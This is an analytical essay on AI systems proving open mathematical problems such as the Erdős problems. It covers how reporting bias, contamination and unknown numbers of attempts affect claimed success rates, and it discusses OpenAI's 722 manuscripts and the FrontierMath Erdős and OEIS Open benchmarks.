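When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, it also named the five other Millennium problems its agents had tried. People who announce AI solutions to Erdős problems seldom say which other problems they tried, or how many. Google DeepMind's two searches are the main exceptions. Readers of most other announcements can learn which problems now have proofs, but not how often the systems fail.

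### From old papers to new proofs

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, saw problem 339 on erdosproblems.com and thought it looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

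Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on another eleven. Many readers took this to mean that the model had proved ten new theorems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers backed down after criticism from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and others. Olson (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken the answers from the internet.

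The searches were still useful. According to a public list started by Terence Tao, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved by February 2026, mostly by finding old papers. For example, Google's Gemini found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that solved problem 1089, although the paper's author had not realized this.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price began giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to look for new proofs. The model made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to problem 333. A few hours later, another user of the website pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

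Their January solution to problem 728 held up better, once mathematicians had agreed on what the problem meant. Later that month, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, which Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI system solving an open problem. In May, Barreto and Price published a solution to problem 1196 with Tao and several other mathematicians. Quanta Magazine counts it among the pair's more significant results.

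The unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946, was far more important than any of these. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing give 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that for large n the highest possible count grows slightly faster than n, but more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture with a construction from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument in a companion paper. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation".

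### Problem 397 and contamination

According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, problem 397 had been the third question on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to it had seemed to be one of the new proofs of January 2026.

Solutions to competition problems circulate widely, so GPT-5.2 Pro's training data may have included one. Contamination means that a system's training data, or the material users gave it, contains a solution or much of one. A copied proof is still valid, but it is weaker evidence that the system can solve unsolved problems, because reproducing an argument is much easier than inventing one.

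Problem 397 would have been weak evidence even if the model had never seen a solution. The Chinese examiners expected some school students to solve it within a few hours. Its place on a list of open problems had made it look much harder.

A literature search can show that contamination was possible but can hardly rule it out. Nobody looking for papers about Erdős problems would have come across the 1981 remark that solved problem 1089. First Proof ran into similar trouble. It was meant to include only problems with unpublished solutions, but Martin Hairer, who set one of the problems, forgot that he had once put a partial proof of it on his website. People found the proof in an internet archive soon after the test began.

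In its search, Google DeepMind's Aletheia gave 13 correct answers to the intended problems, of which eight or nine, depending on the count, were already in the literature. This suggests that in December 2025 a correct AI solution to an Erdős problem listed as open was more likely than not a rediscovery. The proportion of rediscoveries has probably fallen since, because people have found many of the forgotten papers.

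Comparing a new proof with earlier ones helps show whether the model copied it. For problem 281, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that earlier proofs may have influenced the model's answer, but that Tao found its proof "rather different". A different proof makes simple copying unlikely, but the model could still have had subtler help, such as a key idea from a related paper. Experts found this kind of help in two of OpenAI's ten results of August.

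A kernel can't detect any of this. Jiang and colleagues, including Tao, therefore propose a checklist for research claims that covers the result's originality, the resources used and the part people played, as well as the proof's correctness.

### Tao's warnings about the record

The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises several warnings that Tao attached to his list of AI contributions. Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem may therefore have stayed open for fifty years because generations of experts failed to solve it, or because hardly anyone read the paper it appeared in.

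Mathematicians had little reason to work on the obscure problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that most Erdős problems stand alone, so solving one may have no wider consequences. A solution to a minor one was rarely worth sending to a journal. The label "open" was also unreliable. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, changed 111 problems from open to solved. Mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

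Tao also noticed that solutions tend to be simpler when AI systems do more of the work. He attributed this partly to selection. Running an autonomous system on hundreds of obscure problems takes little effort, and some of them turn out to be easy, whereas harder problems still needed a person to plan the proof. A list of fully autonomous solutions will therefore contain disproportionately many easy problems.

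Tao's most general warning is about reporting bias: people tend to announce successes but not failures. In a post of 17 January, Tao (2026) explained that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little incentive to say so, and if they do, the news is less likely to spread on social media. The reports people hear are therefore "highly skewed towards the positive results".

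Research papers are affected too. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used an AI model to examine 32,944 mathematics preprints from 1 March to 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution. These papers discussed 717 named open problems, and their authors described 510 of them (71%) as fully resolved. Jin and colleagues note that nobody independently verified those claims for the study.

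Mathematicians rarely write papers about problems on which they made no progress, so the share of open problems that AI helps to resolve could be far below the 71% found in papers. Suppose that AI solves only 2% of the problems it is tried on, and that people write up every success. If they also wrote up just one failure in about 120, 71% of the problems in their papers would be solved. The real rate for these papers may well be higher than 2%, since many authors worked closely with the AI, but it can't be calculated from the 71%.

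### A database that includes the failures

To reduce this bias, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven compiled a public database of both successful and unsuccessful attempts by leading language models to solve open problems, including the Erdős problems. Tao concluded from it that the true success rate on Erdős problems was "only on the level of a percentage point or two".

More than 600 problems were still open at the time, so a rate of 1% to 2% would yield roughly six to twelve solutions. Tao thought this was an impressive number of contributions, though he noted that the solved problems were overwhelmingly among the easiest. He saw no sign that a typical Erdős problem was within reach.

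Google DeepMind's searches, which also counted failures, gave similar figures of less than 1% for Aletheia and 2.5% for AlphaProof Nexus. The similarity is reassuring, but the figures are only roughly comparable because the searches used different systems and different criteria for success. The database figure also applies only to the models available in January 2026, not to the much stronger models of that autumn.

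A model with a 1% success rate might solve the same one problem in every 100 each time it tries and never solve the other 99, or it might have a 1% chance on every problem at every attempt. Running the model again would solve nothing new in the first case, but in the second, 100 independent attempts at a single problem would have a 63% chance of solving it. Tao thought that only 1% to 2% of the open problems were simple enough for the tools of the time, which suggests that the first case was closer to the truth.

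### What one success shows if nobody knows how many problems were tried

Suppose that a system solves each problem with probability p, and that its successes are independent. It fails on all of n problems with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 300, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A developer whose system fails 99 times out of 100 is therefore very likely to have something to announce. The same calculation gave a 64% chance of at least one false finding in twenty tests of useless drugs, but here every success can be a valid proof.

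We can compare this system with one that solves 10% of problems. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is the stronger one than if it is the weaker one. Readers should multiply their starting odds that the system is the stronger one by this ratio.

| Problems tried | Chance that a 1% solver has at least one success | Chance that a 10% solver has at least one success | Likelihood ratio |
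|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65.1% | 6.8 |
| 30 | 26.0% | 95.8% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 63.4% | over 99.99% | 1.6 |
| 300 | 95.1% | over 99.99% | 1.05 |

If the developer named one problem in advance and the system solved it, a reader who began with even odds should be about 91% confident that the system is the stronger one. If the developer tried 300 problems and said only that at least one attempt had succeeded, the reader should be only about 51% confident.

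Readers often don't know n, the number of problems tried. Suppose a reader thinks the developer is equally likely to have tried one problem or 300, and would announce any success. A 1% solver then produces an announcement with probability (1% + 95.1%)/2, or about 48%, and a 10% solver with probability (10% + 100%)/2, or about 55%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.14, so the announcement is nearly useless for telling the two solvers apart. This is true even though the reader gave a 50% chance to the developer having tried only one problem, in which case a success would be informative. The reason is that a 1% solver with a success to announce has almost certainly tried 300 problems.

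For the same average success rate, differences in difficulty make at least one success even more likely. Suppose the weaker system has a 90% chance of solving each of three easy problems out of the 300 and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is only 0.9%, but its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.1^3, or 99.9%. The Erdős problems vary so much in difficulty that a few easy ones are enough to make at least one success almost certain.

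Readers can estimate a solver's success rate only if they know how many problems it tried as well as how many it solved. On 300 problems, a solver with a 1% success rate would average three successes and one with a 10% rate would average 30, so knowing both numbers would make them easy to tell apart. But ten successes are about equally likely from a 1% solver that tried 1,000 problems and a 10% solver that tried 100. Readers of OpenAI's August release knew the number of successes but not the number of attempts.

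### Why one hard success still counts

A single success can refute a claim that something is impossible, however many failures preceded it. In February 2026 Scientific American wrote that language models "have yet to contribute a proof that would create buzz" if a human had found it. In May, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which proved wrong anyone who had concluded that language models could never produce such a proof. *About FrontierMath*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, similarly calls AI's best mathematical results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions. It adds that it is hard to tell how common such results are among problems of significant interest, and offers Epoch AI's own fixed set of open problems as a "denominator".

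A success shows that a system can solve the problem at some cost, which depends on how often the system fails. If each attempt costs $100 and a system succeeds in 1% of attempts, a solution costs $10,000 on average. For a system that succeeds in 10% of attempts, the average is $1,000. A university department might be able to afford only the second system.

Famous problems also leave less room for selection because there are fewer of them. Suppose mathematicians regard 20 problems as comparable to the one a system has solved. Even if the developer tried them all, a system that solves 1% of such problems would have an 18% chance of at least one success, against 88% for a system that solves 10%. The likelihood ratio is 4.8, much better than the 1.05 for 300 problems. Contamination is also less likely, since specialists would probably know of an earlier solution. Most specialists had expected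 the unit distance conjecture to be true, so a disproof is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the literature.

However, a developer can make many attempts at one famous problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts at one problem have a 95% chance of at least one success, the same as single attempts at 300 problems. The unit distance result also came from a wider effort. OpenAI said in its August announcement that it had discovered the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model, and that it continues to evaluate its models on open research problems.

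Days after the May announcement, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. This second success is more informative than the first in one respect, because OpenAI's success had already singled out the conjecture, so Anthropic was not picking its best result from hundreds of problems. But people now knew that the conjecture was false, so a solver would know to look for a disproof rather than a proof, and Anthropic might not have reported a failure.

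### Why 722 manuscripts from 4,000 problems give no success rate

In September 2026 OpenAI said that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it did not name them or say how many the model had tried. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the release, which includes Lean versions of many of the proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and statistics about the problems attempted. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model.

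ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, which draws on the New York Times, reports that the problems came from new tests OpenAI built out of unsolved research problems because its models had mastered the older tests, which used competition questions. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a claimed partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis.

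OpenAI grouped the 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results. A family can contain a main result together with companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If the model proved the same theorem in three ways, three manuscripts could come from a single problem. Dividing 722 by 4,000, which gives 18%, therefore does not give the share of problems that the model solved.

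Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but the actual success rate could be lower or higher. It could be lower because some of the results are only partial solutions and some of the proofs may be wrong. It could be higher because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, and may have left out correct solutions to minor problems, and because a single family of results could answer more than one of the original 4,000 problems.

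Because of these uncertainties, the published totals are consistent with success rates as different as 5% and 17.5%. The rate is 5% if 200 families each contain a complete and correct solution to one of the problems and OpenAI left no solutions out. It is 17.5% if 300 families contain such a solution and OpenAI left out another 400 correct solutions because they seemed minor.

It is also unclear what kind of problems the 4,000 were. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and they suspected that the model had posed some itself. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports this and says OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about it. If the mathematicians are right, even an exact success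 rate would not show how well the model does on problems that people had already tried to solve.

The best remedy would be a list of all 4,000 problems with the outcome of each. Sutherland thinks OpenAI should publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Mathematicians could then judge how hard the solved and unsolved problems were, and notice any that the literature had already settled. Even without such a list, the October release improved on the August one, which gave no number of attempts.

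OpenAI also disclosed that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. This average appears to cover only the results it published. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 families. That is still a small amount of computing, but it is roughly ten times the disclosed average.

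OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people helped the model much less than they did with Navier–Stokes. But it did not publish the prompts, and outsiders cannot use the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims "as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. A Lean file can establish that a theorem is true without the prompts or access to the model, but it does not show how many prompts or agents produced it.

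### What later checking found

About half of the results had not been fully verified when OpenAI published them. This is a serious weakness, because proofs that no kernel has accepted can be wrong, and the expected number of wrong proofs grows with the size of the release. If only 5% of the about 360 unverified manuscripts contained a fatal error, 18 would be wrong.

The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Related manuscripts can fail together, so three of them are not three independent pieces of evidence.

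OpenAI also revised fourteen other papers. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation among the changes. Some of these changes were probably minor, but Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that several of the amended papers had contained mistakes that invalidated their results.

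Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's later report credits outside experts. Either way, the company could have avoided the embarrassment by waiting. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought it should have started by announcing the manuscripts that had Lean proofs.

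Lee reported in October that OpenAI claimed to have formalised 300 of the main results. Infobae put the share at about 42% in late November. The two figures agree if each of the 722 manuscripts has one main result, since 300 is about 42% of 722. On that count, more than half of the main results still had no formal proof. Sutherland expected most of these to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

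Experts have been slow to work through the rest. The list of abstracts alone is about 40 pages long. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought only seven were relevant, and found only one that had been formally verified. A colleague of Lee's tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

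AI checkers can help find errors, but their results need the same caution as the provers' results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra, found mistakes in 11 of OpenAI's preprints. The figure comes from a table of selected results, which may leave out preprints in which the checker found nothing, so it does not show that most of the 722 contain mistakes. A mistake also need not be fatal. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of the unformalised manuscripts and have specialists read every one, as the maintainers of Formal Conjectures did with 100 of their own statements.

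## FrontierMath Erdős, a test on 68 problems fixed in advance

FrontierMath Erdős was released five weeks before OpenAI's October manuscripts. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom of erdosproblems.com picked 68 unsolved conjectures, gave five AI models the same budget for each conjecture, and published every outcome. The best model resolved two. OpenAI has not said which of the roughly 4,000 problems behind its manuscripts its model failed to solve.

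### How the test works

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 1,217 problems on Bloom's website, of which 652 were unsolved. Bloom looked for the most difficult and interesting of these. A proof or disproof of any problem he chose had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. One of his choices is the Erdős–Straus conjecture, that for every whole number n above 2, 4/n is a sum of three different fractions with 1 on top. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20.

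Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The model could run programs and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but had no internet access or human help. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, and an answer counted only if Comparator accepted it.

This design removes most of the weaknesses that Tao found in announced results. As with First Proof, nobody can leave out the failures. Readers know what each attempt cost and that no mathematician steered it, and they can compare models on the same problems. Because the conjectures were open, the models had no complete solution to copy. They could still combine ideas from old papers, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

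### What two out of 68 shows

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved problems 74 and 126. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Problem 126 is about the primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes that divide them are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that the number of such primes is at least a constant multiple of log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it is at least a constant multiple of √n, which grows much faster than log n. The proof took 16 hours and cost $247.

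Problem 74 is about colouring networks so that linked points have different colours. A network is bipartite if two colours are enough. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some infinite networks need infinitely many colours even though every finite part is very nearly bipartite. Astra disproved this for $218 by showing that three colours are enough if the finite parts are close enough to being bipartite.

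Two out of 68 is 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10%. For the models that resolved none, the interval is 0% to about 5%. A model that could solve 1% of such conjectures would fail on all 68 about half the time, so a score of zero is weak evidence that a model can't solve any problem of this kind.

These intervals describe how the models would do on further conjectures that Bloom might have picked by the same standards. They also treat each conjecture as an independent trial, which is only roughly right, so they somewhat understate the uncertainty. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, and the test has a separate conjecture for each. A proof that the answer is 6 would settle all three and add more than four percentage points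 to a model's score. Seven other problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, and one new insight might settle several of them.

The scores alone can't show that Astra is better than any particular rival. If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good and had solved two conjectures between them, Astra would have solved both about a quarter of the time. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives other evidence for ranking Astra higher. It reports that Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index, which combines results from many tests.

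### The disproof of problem 1

Astra also disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns how closely one can pack whole numbers if every selection of them must have a different sum.

The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, since their 16 possible selections give each sum from 0 to 15 once. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. A set of n numbers has 2^n selections. If N is the largest number, all the sums lie between 0 and nN, so N must be at least about 2^n/n. Erdős and Leo Moser raised this lower bound to a constant multiple of 2^n/√n. Erdős conjectured that N must be at least a constant multiple of 2^n.

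The question is therefore how small the ratio N/2^n can get. For 1, 2, 4 and 8 it is 8/16, or 0.5, and for 3, 5, 6 and 7 it is 7/16, or about 0.44. The best known construction, by Tom Bohman, brought it down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the ratio can be made arbitrarily small, so no constant works and the conjecture is false. It built the sets from a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero. The proof doesn't show how large a set must be to reach a given ratio, but Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work would probably establish this.

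The disproof cost $405, although the limit was $300. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so the attempts that ran out of budget had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt and kept only the solutions that had cost $300 or less.

The disproof of the conjecture, which had been open for 95 years, is valid despite the overspending on computing. Comparator accepted the disproof, and Bloom has since rewritten the argument in terms of lattices, which he finds more natural.

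Counting the disproof would have raised Astra's score to 3 out of 68, or 4.4%, by letting it spend more than the other models. Raising the limit to $405 for every model after seeing this result would have been no better, because the result would then have determined the limit. Mathematicians should still believe the disproof of problem 1, but a comparison of the five models at $300 should exclude it.

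The result, 3 out of 68, is a fair estimate of what Astra can do with a larger budget of about $545 per attempt. Every unsuccessful attempt in the run cost at least that much, and the extra money was spent by accident, not because an attempt looked promising.

Adamczewski and Bloom admit that their correction is imperfect. The tool that showed Astra its remaining budget calculated it with the wrong prices. When Astra had actually spent $300, the tool showed about $140 remaining. With the correct figure, Astra might have worked differently, perhaps by starting to write its Lean proof earlier.

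### One attempt and several attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom also reran Astra on most of the list, often with more money or different settings. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, it resolved five conjectures.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
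| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures, or 7%, at least once in several attempts. That is more than twice the benchmark score, but the benchmark score is the share it resolves in a single attempt. The formula for trying many problems once also applies to trying one problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

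Astra proved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1/3 for such a problem, three attempts have a 70% chance of producing at least one proof. A new attempt would still fail two times out of three, though someone who hears only that Astra solved the problem may expect it to succeed again.

Even 1/3 is probably too high, because the table includes only problems that Astra solved at least once. If q is 10%, three attempts have a 27% chance of at least one success, and when at least one succeeds, the average share of successful attempts is 37%. A problem that Astra can rarely solve will therefore look much easier if people learn about it only when it has been solved. The estimate is also very uncertain, since with only three attempts the 95% interval for q runs from about 1% to 91%.

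Luck seems to have mattered for problem 548. Astra's proof cost $363, but in the benchmark run Astra failed on the same problem after spending more than $545, though the settings may have differed.

All ten attempts at Problems 74 and 126 succeeded for less than $300 each, so a second benchmark run would probably have solved both again. After a quick examination, Adamczewski and Bloom think the ten solutions contain six different arguments, three for each problem. That makes it unlikely that Astra was just repeating one proof it had seen.

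These repeats also strengthen the case that Astra is better than the other models, at least on problems 74 and 126. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would fail both a quarter of the time, so one model's failures are weak evidence. But if all four other models had been that good, the chance of all eight attempts failing would have been only 1 in 256.

At the other extreme, Astra made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, between two and five at each, and every attempt failed. If each attempt had had even a 5% chance of success, all 172 would fail only about once in 7,000 times. Tao had suspected in January that a few problems were within the reach of AI and the rest were not. Astra's results look much the same on a harder list. It solves two conjectures reliably and three occasionally, and it has little chance on most of the others.

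This affects what a solution costs. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost at roughly $10,000, which is $300 per attempt divided by a 3% success rate. That average is fair for someone who would accept a solution to any conjecture on the list, but someone who cares about a particular conjecture could spend $10,000 on 33 attempts and still have nothing. The benchmark run cost about $20,000. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five conjectures.

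### Seventeen solutions by the end of October

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, including these five, according to the benchmark page that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The page lists Epoch AI's official runs separately from its extra attempts and from outside solutions, and only the official runs count towards a model's score.

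A quarter of the list is a large share after two months, but it combines the work of everyone who tried, so it is not any single system's success rate. Some of the outside solutions may have passed a weaker check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 solved problems with Lean code among the 372 in the October release. Engadget notes that OpenAI did not publish the computing time for each problem, so outsiders can't tell how many of its solutions would have cost less than $300.

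Still, a list fixed by outsiders makes an announcement like OpenAI's more informative. Suppose ten of the 17 solutions came from OpenAI's new model. It would then have solved at least ten of the 68 conjectures on Bloom's list, or about 15%. Unreported failures couldn't inflate this figure, because Bloom had already fixed the list, and trying any conjectures OpenAI had skipped could only raise it. The number of attempts and the budget would still be unknown, so the result should be compared with the five conjectures Astra solved over all attempts, not with Astra's benchmark score.

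The solutions will eventually enter the training data of new models. This was not a problem through the end of October, because no model tested had a knowledge cutoff later than June 2026. After that, Adamczewski and Bloom plan to drop any conjecture solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This is the right way to avoid contamination, but the remaining list will be harder than the original.

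### Why open problems give low scores

Removing solved problems makes a test harder because the easier ones are usually solved first. Suppose a list has 20 easy problems, which a model solves 90% of the time, and 80 hard ones, which it solves 1% of the time. On average it solves about 19 of the 100. If a second model that is exactly as good is then given the remaining 81, it will solve between two and three, or about 3%, because only about two easy problems are left. A reader who compared 19% with 3% would conclude that the second model was much worse.

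Bloom's list left out problems that had already been solved. Epoch AI says he estimated that AI systems had solved three to five Erdős problems of similar quality before August 2026. An internal version of Astra had solved two of them, 146 and 183, for OpenAI's August release. If those two had been on the list and Astra had solved them again within the budget, its score would have been 4 out of 70, or nearly 6%. People had also solved many good Erdős problems over the decades, so a test on problems that are still open is little evidence of how often Astra could match human mathematicians' past work.

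The same effect probably makes the older models look worse. GPT-5.5 had been available since April, and people were already trying public models on the Erdős problems. Any important problem that GPT-5.5 could easily solve had a good chance of being solved before Bloom made his list. Its score of zero therefore reflects both the model's limits and how few such problems remained. Momus was at a similar disadvantage in First Proof's second round.

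Bloom's preference for difficult problems also lowers the score, compared with a random sample of open Erdős problems. His other preferences could raise or lower it. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the list leans towards topics that Bloom and Erdős liked, and another expert might have chosen problems that are easier or harder for AI systems.

The requirement to write answers in Lean also lowers the score. The written proof of an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but a later formal version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A model that found such an argument during the test would almost certainly reach its spending limit before it could formalise it. The test also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, though mathematicians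 would often value that almost as much as a solution.

Short, self-contained proofs have an advantage, and Astra's proof of problem 548 is a good example. The problem is the Erdős–Sós conjecture that, when n is at least k, every network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points. A tree is a connected network without loops. For k = 3, the only tree is a path of two links, and a network with more than n/2 links must contain one because some point has at least two links.

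For the general case, Astra considers every ordering of the n points and, in each one, counts the points linked to the first point. If the network has m links, these counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!. Astra then proves by induction that if the network lacks some tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, which contradicts the assumption that there are more links than this. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It needs hardly any earlier theory, so it takes far less work to formalise than the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

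Leaving out conjectures that are hard to state in Lean probably makes the score higher than it would be across mathematics as a whole, because Lean's library tends to be most useful in subjects whose basic objects it already defines.

A misstated conjecture could also raise the score. Fifty of the 68 statements came from Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI acknowledged at the launch that it was not expert in Lean and was looking for more reviewers. Bloom has studied all five of Astra's solutions and describes them as answers to the intended problems, so misstatements are unlikely to have affected Astra's score.

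Most of these effects lower Astra's score relative to its success rate on important open problems. Nobody knows how large they are, so the score can't be corrected for them. It is best read as the share of problems Astra could solve and formalise for $300 each, on a hard list from which others had already solved the easier problems.

### OEIS Open and the effect of choosing easier conjectures

The same kind of test gives far higher scores when the conjectures are easier. OEIS Open, which Adamczewski released in August, uses the 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences on which Google DeepMind had run AlphaProof Nexus. Google DeepMind had its model Gemini pick 500 from 2,649 open conjectures, then dropped eight for technical reasons. It asked Gemini for conjectures that were interesting but not famous, and were "good candidates for automated theorem-proving", whereas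 Bloom was looking for difficult ones.

Few people had worked on most of these conjectures. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

| Model | OEIS Open, $50 each | Random 100 from OEIS Open, $200 each | FrontierMath Erdős, $300 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | | |
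| GPT-5.5 | 26% | | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 44% | 0% |

Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of 100 conjectures from OEIS Open and none of Bloom's 68 problems, although it had more money to spend on each of Bloom's. If the two lists were equally hard, the chance of such a difference would be practically zero. The programs that ran the models differed slightly, but Adamczewski found that the extra features later used for FrontierMath Erdős made no difference on OEIS Open. Nearly all of the gap must therefore come from the choice of problems. Neither result is Claude Fable 5's success rate on open problems in general.

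Models that all score zero on FrontierMath Erdős can also get different scores on OEIS Open. With 492 conjectures, the 95% interval around a score of 30% is only about four percentage points either way. Models solved roughly ten percentage points more of these conjectures for each tenfold increase in spending, with no sign of levelling off at $200. They have solved too few of Bloom's conjectures to show whether a similar trend holds there.

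Some of the OEIS successes are not real solutions, because the Lean statements were wrong. OEIS contributors found examples as soon as they looked at the results. In one supposed disproof, two sequences were apparently mixed up in the Lean statement. Another conjecture was about positive whole numbers, but its Lean version also covered zero, and a model disproved that version by using zero as a counterexample.

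Adamczewski (2026), in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, told the contributors to be sceptical of any conjecture that a model had settled for less than $5. The rule is sensible, but the average success cost only $6 to $10, depending on the model, so the rule probably casts doubt on many of the successes. Astra's cheapest success on Bloom's list cost $47.
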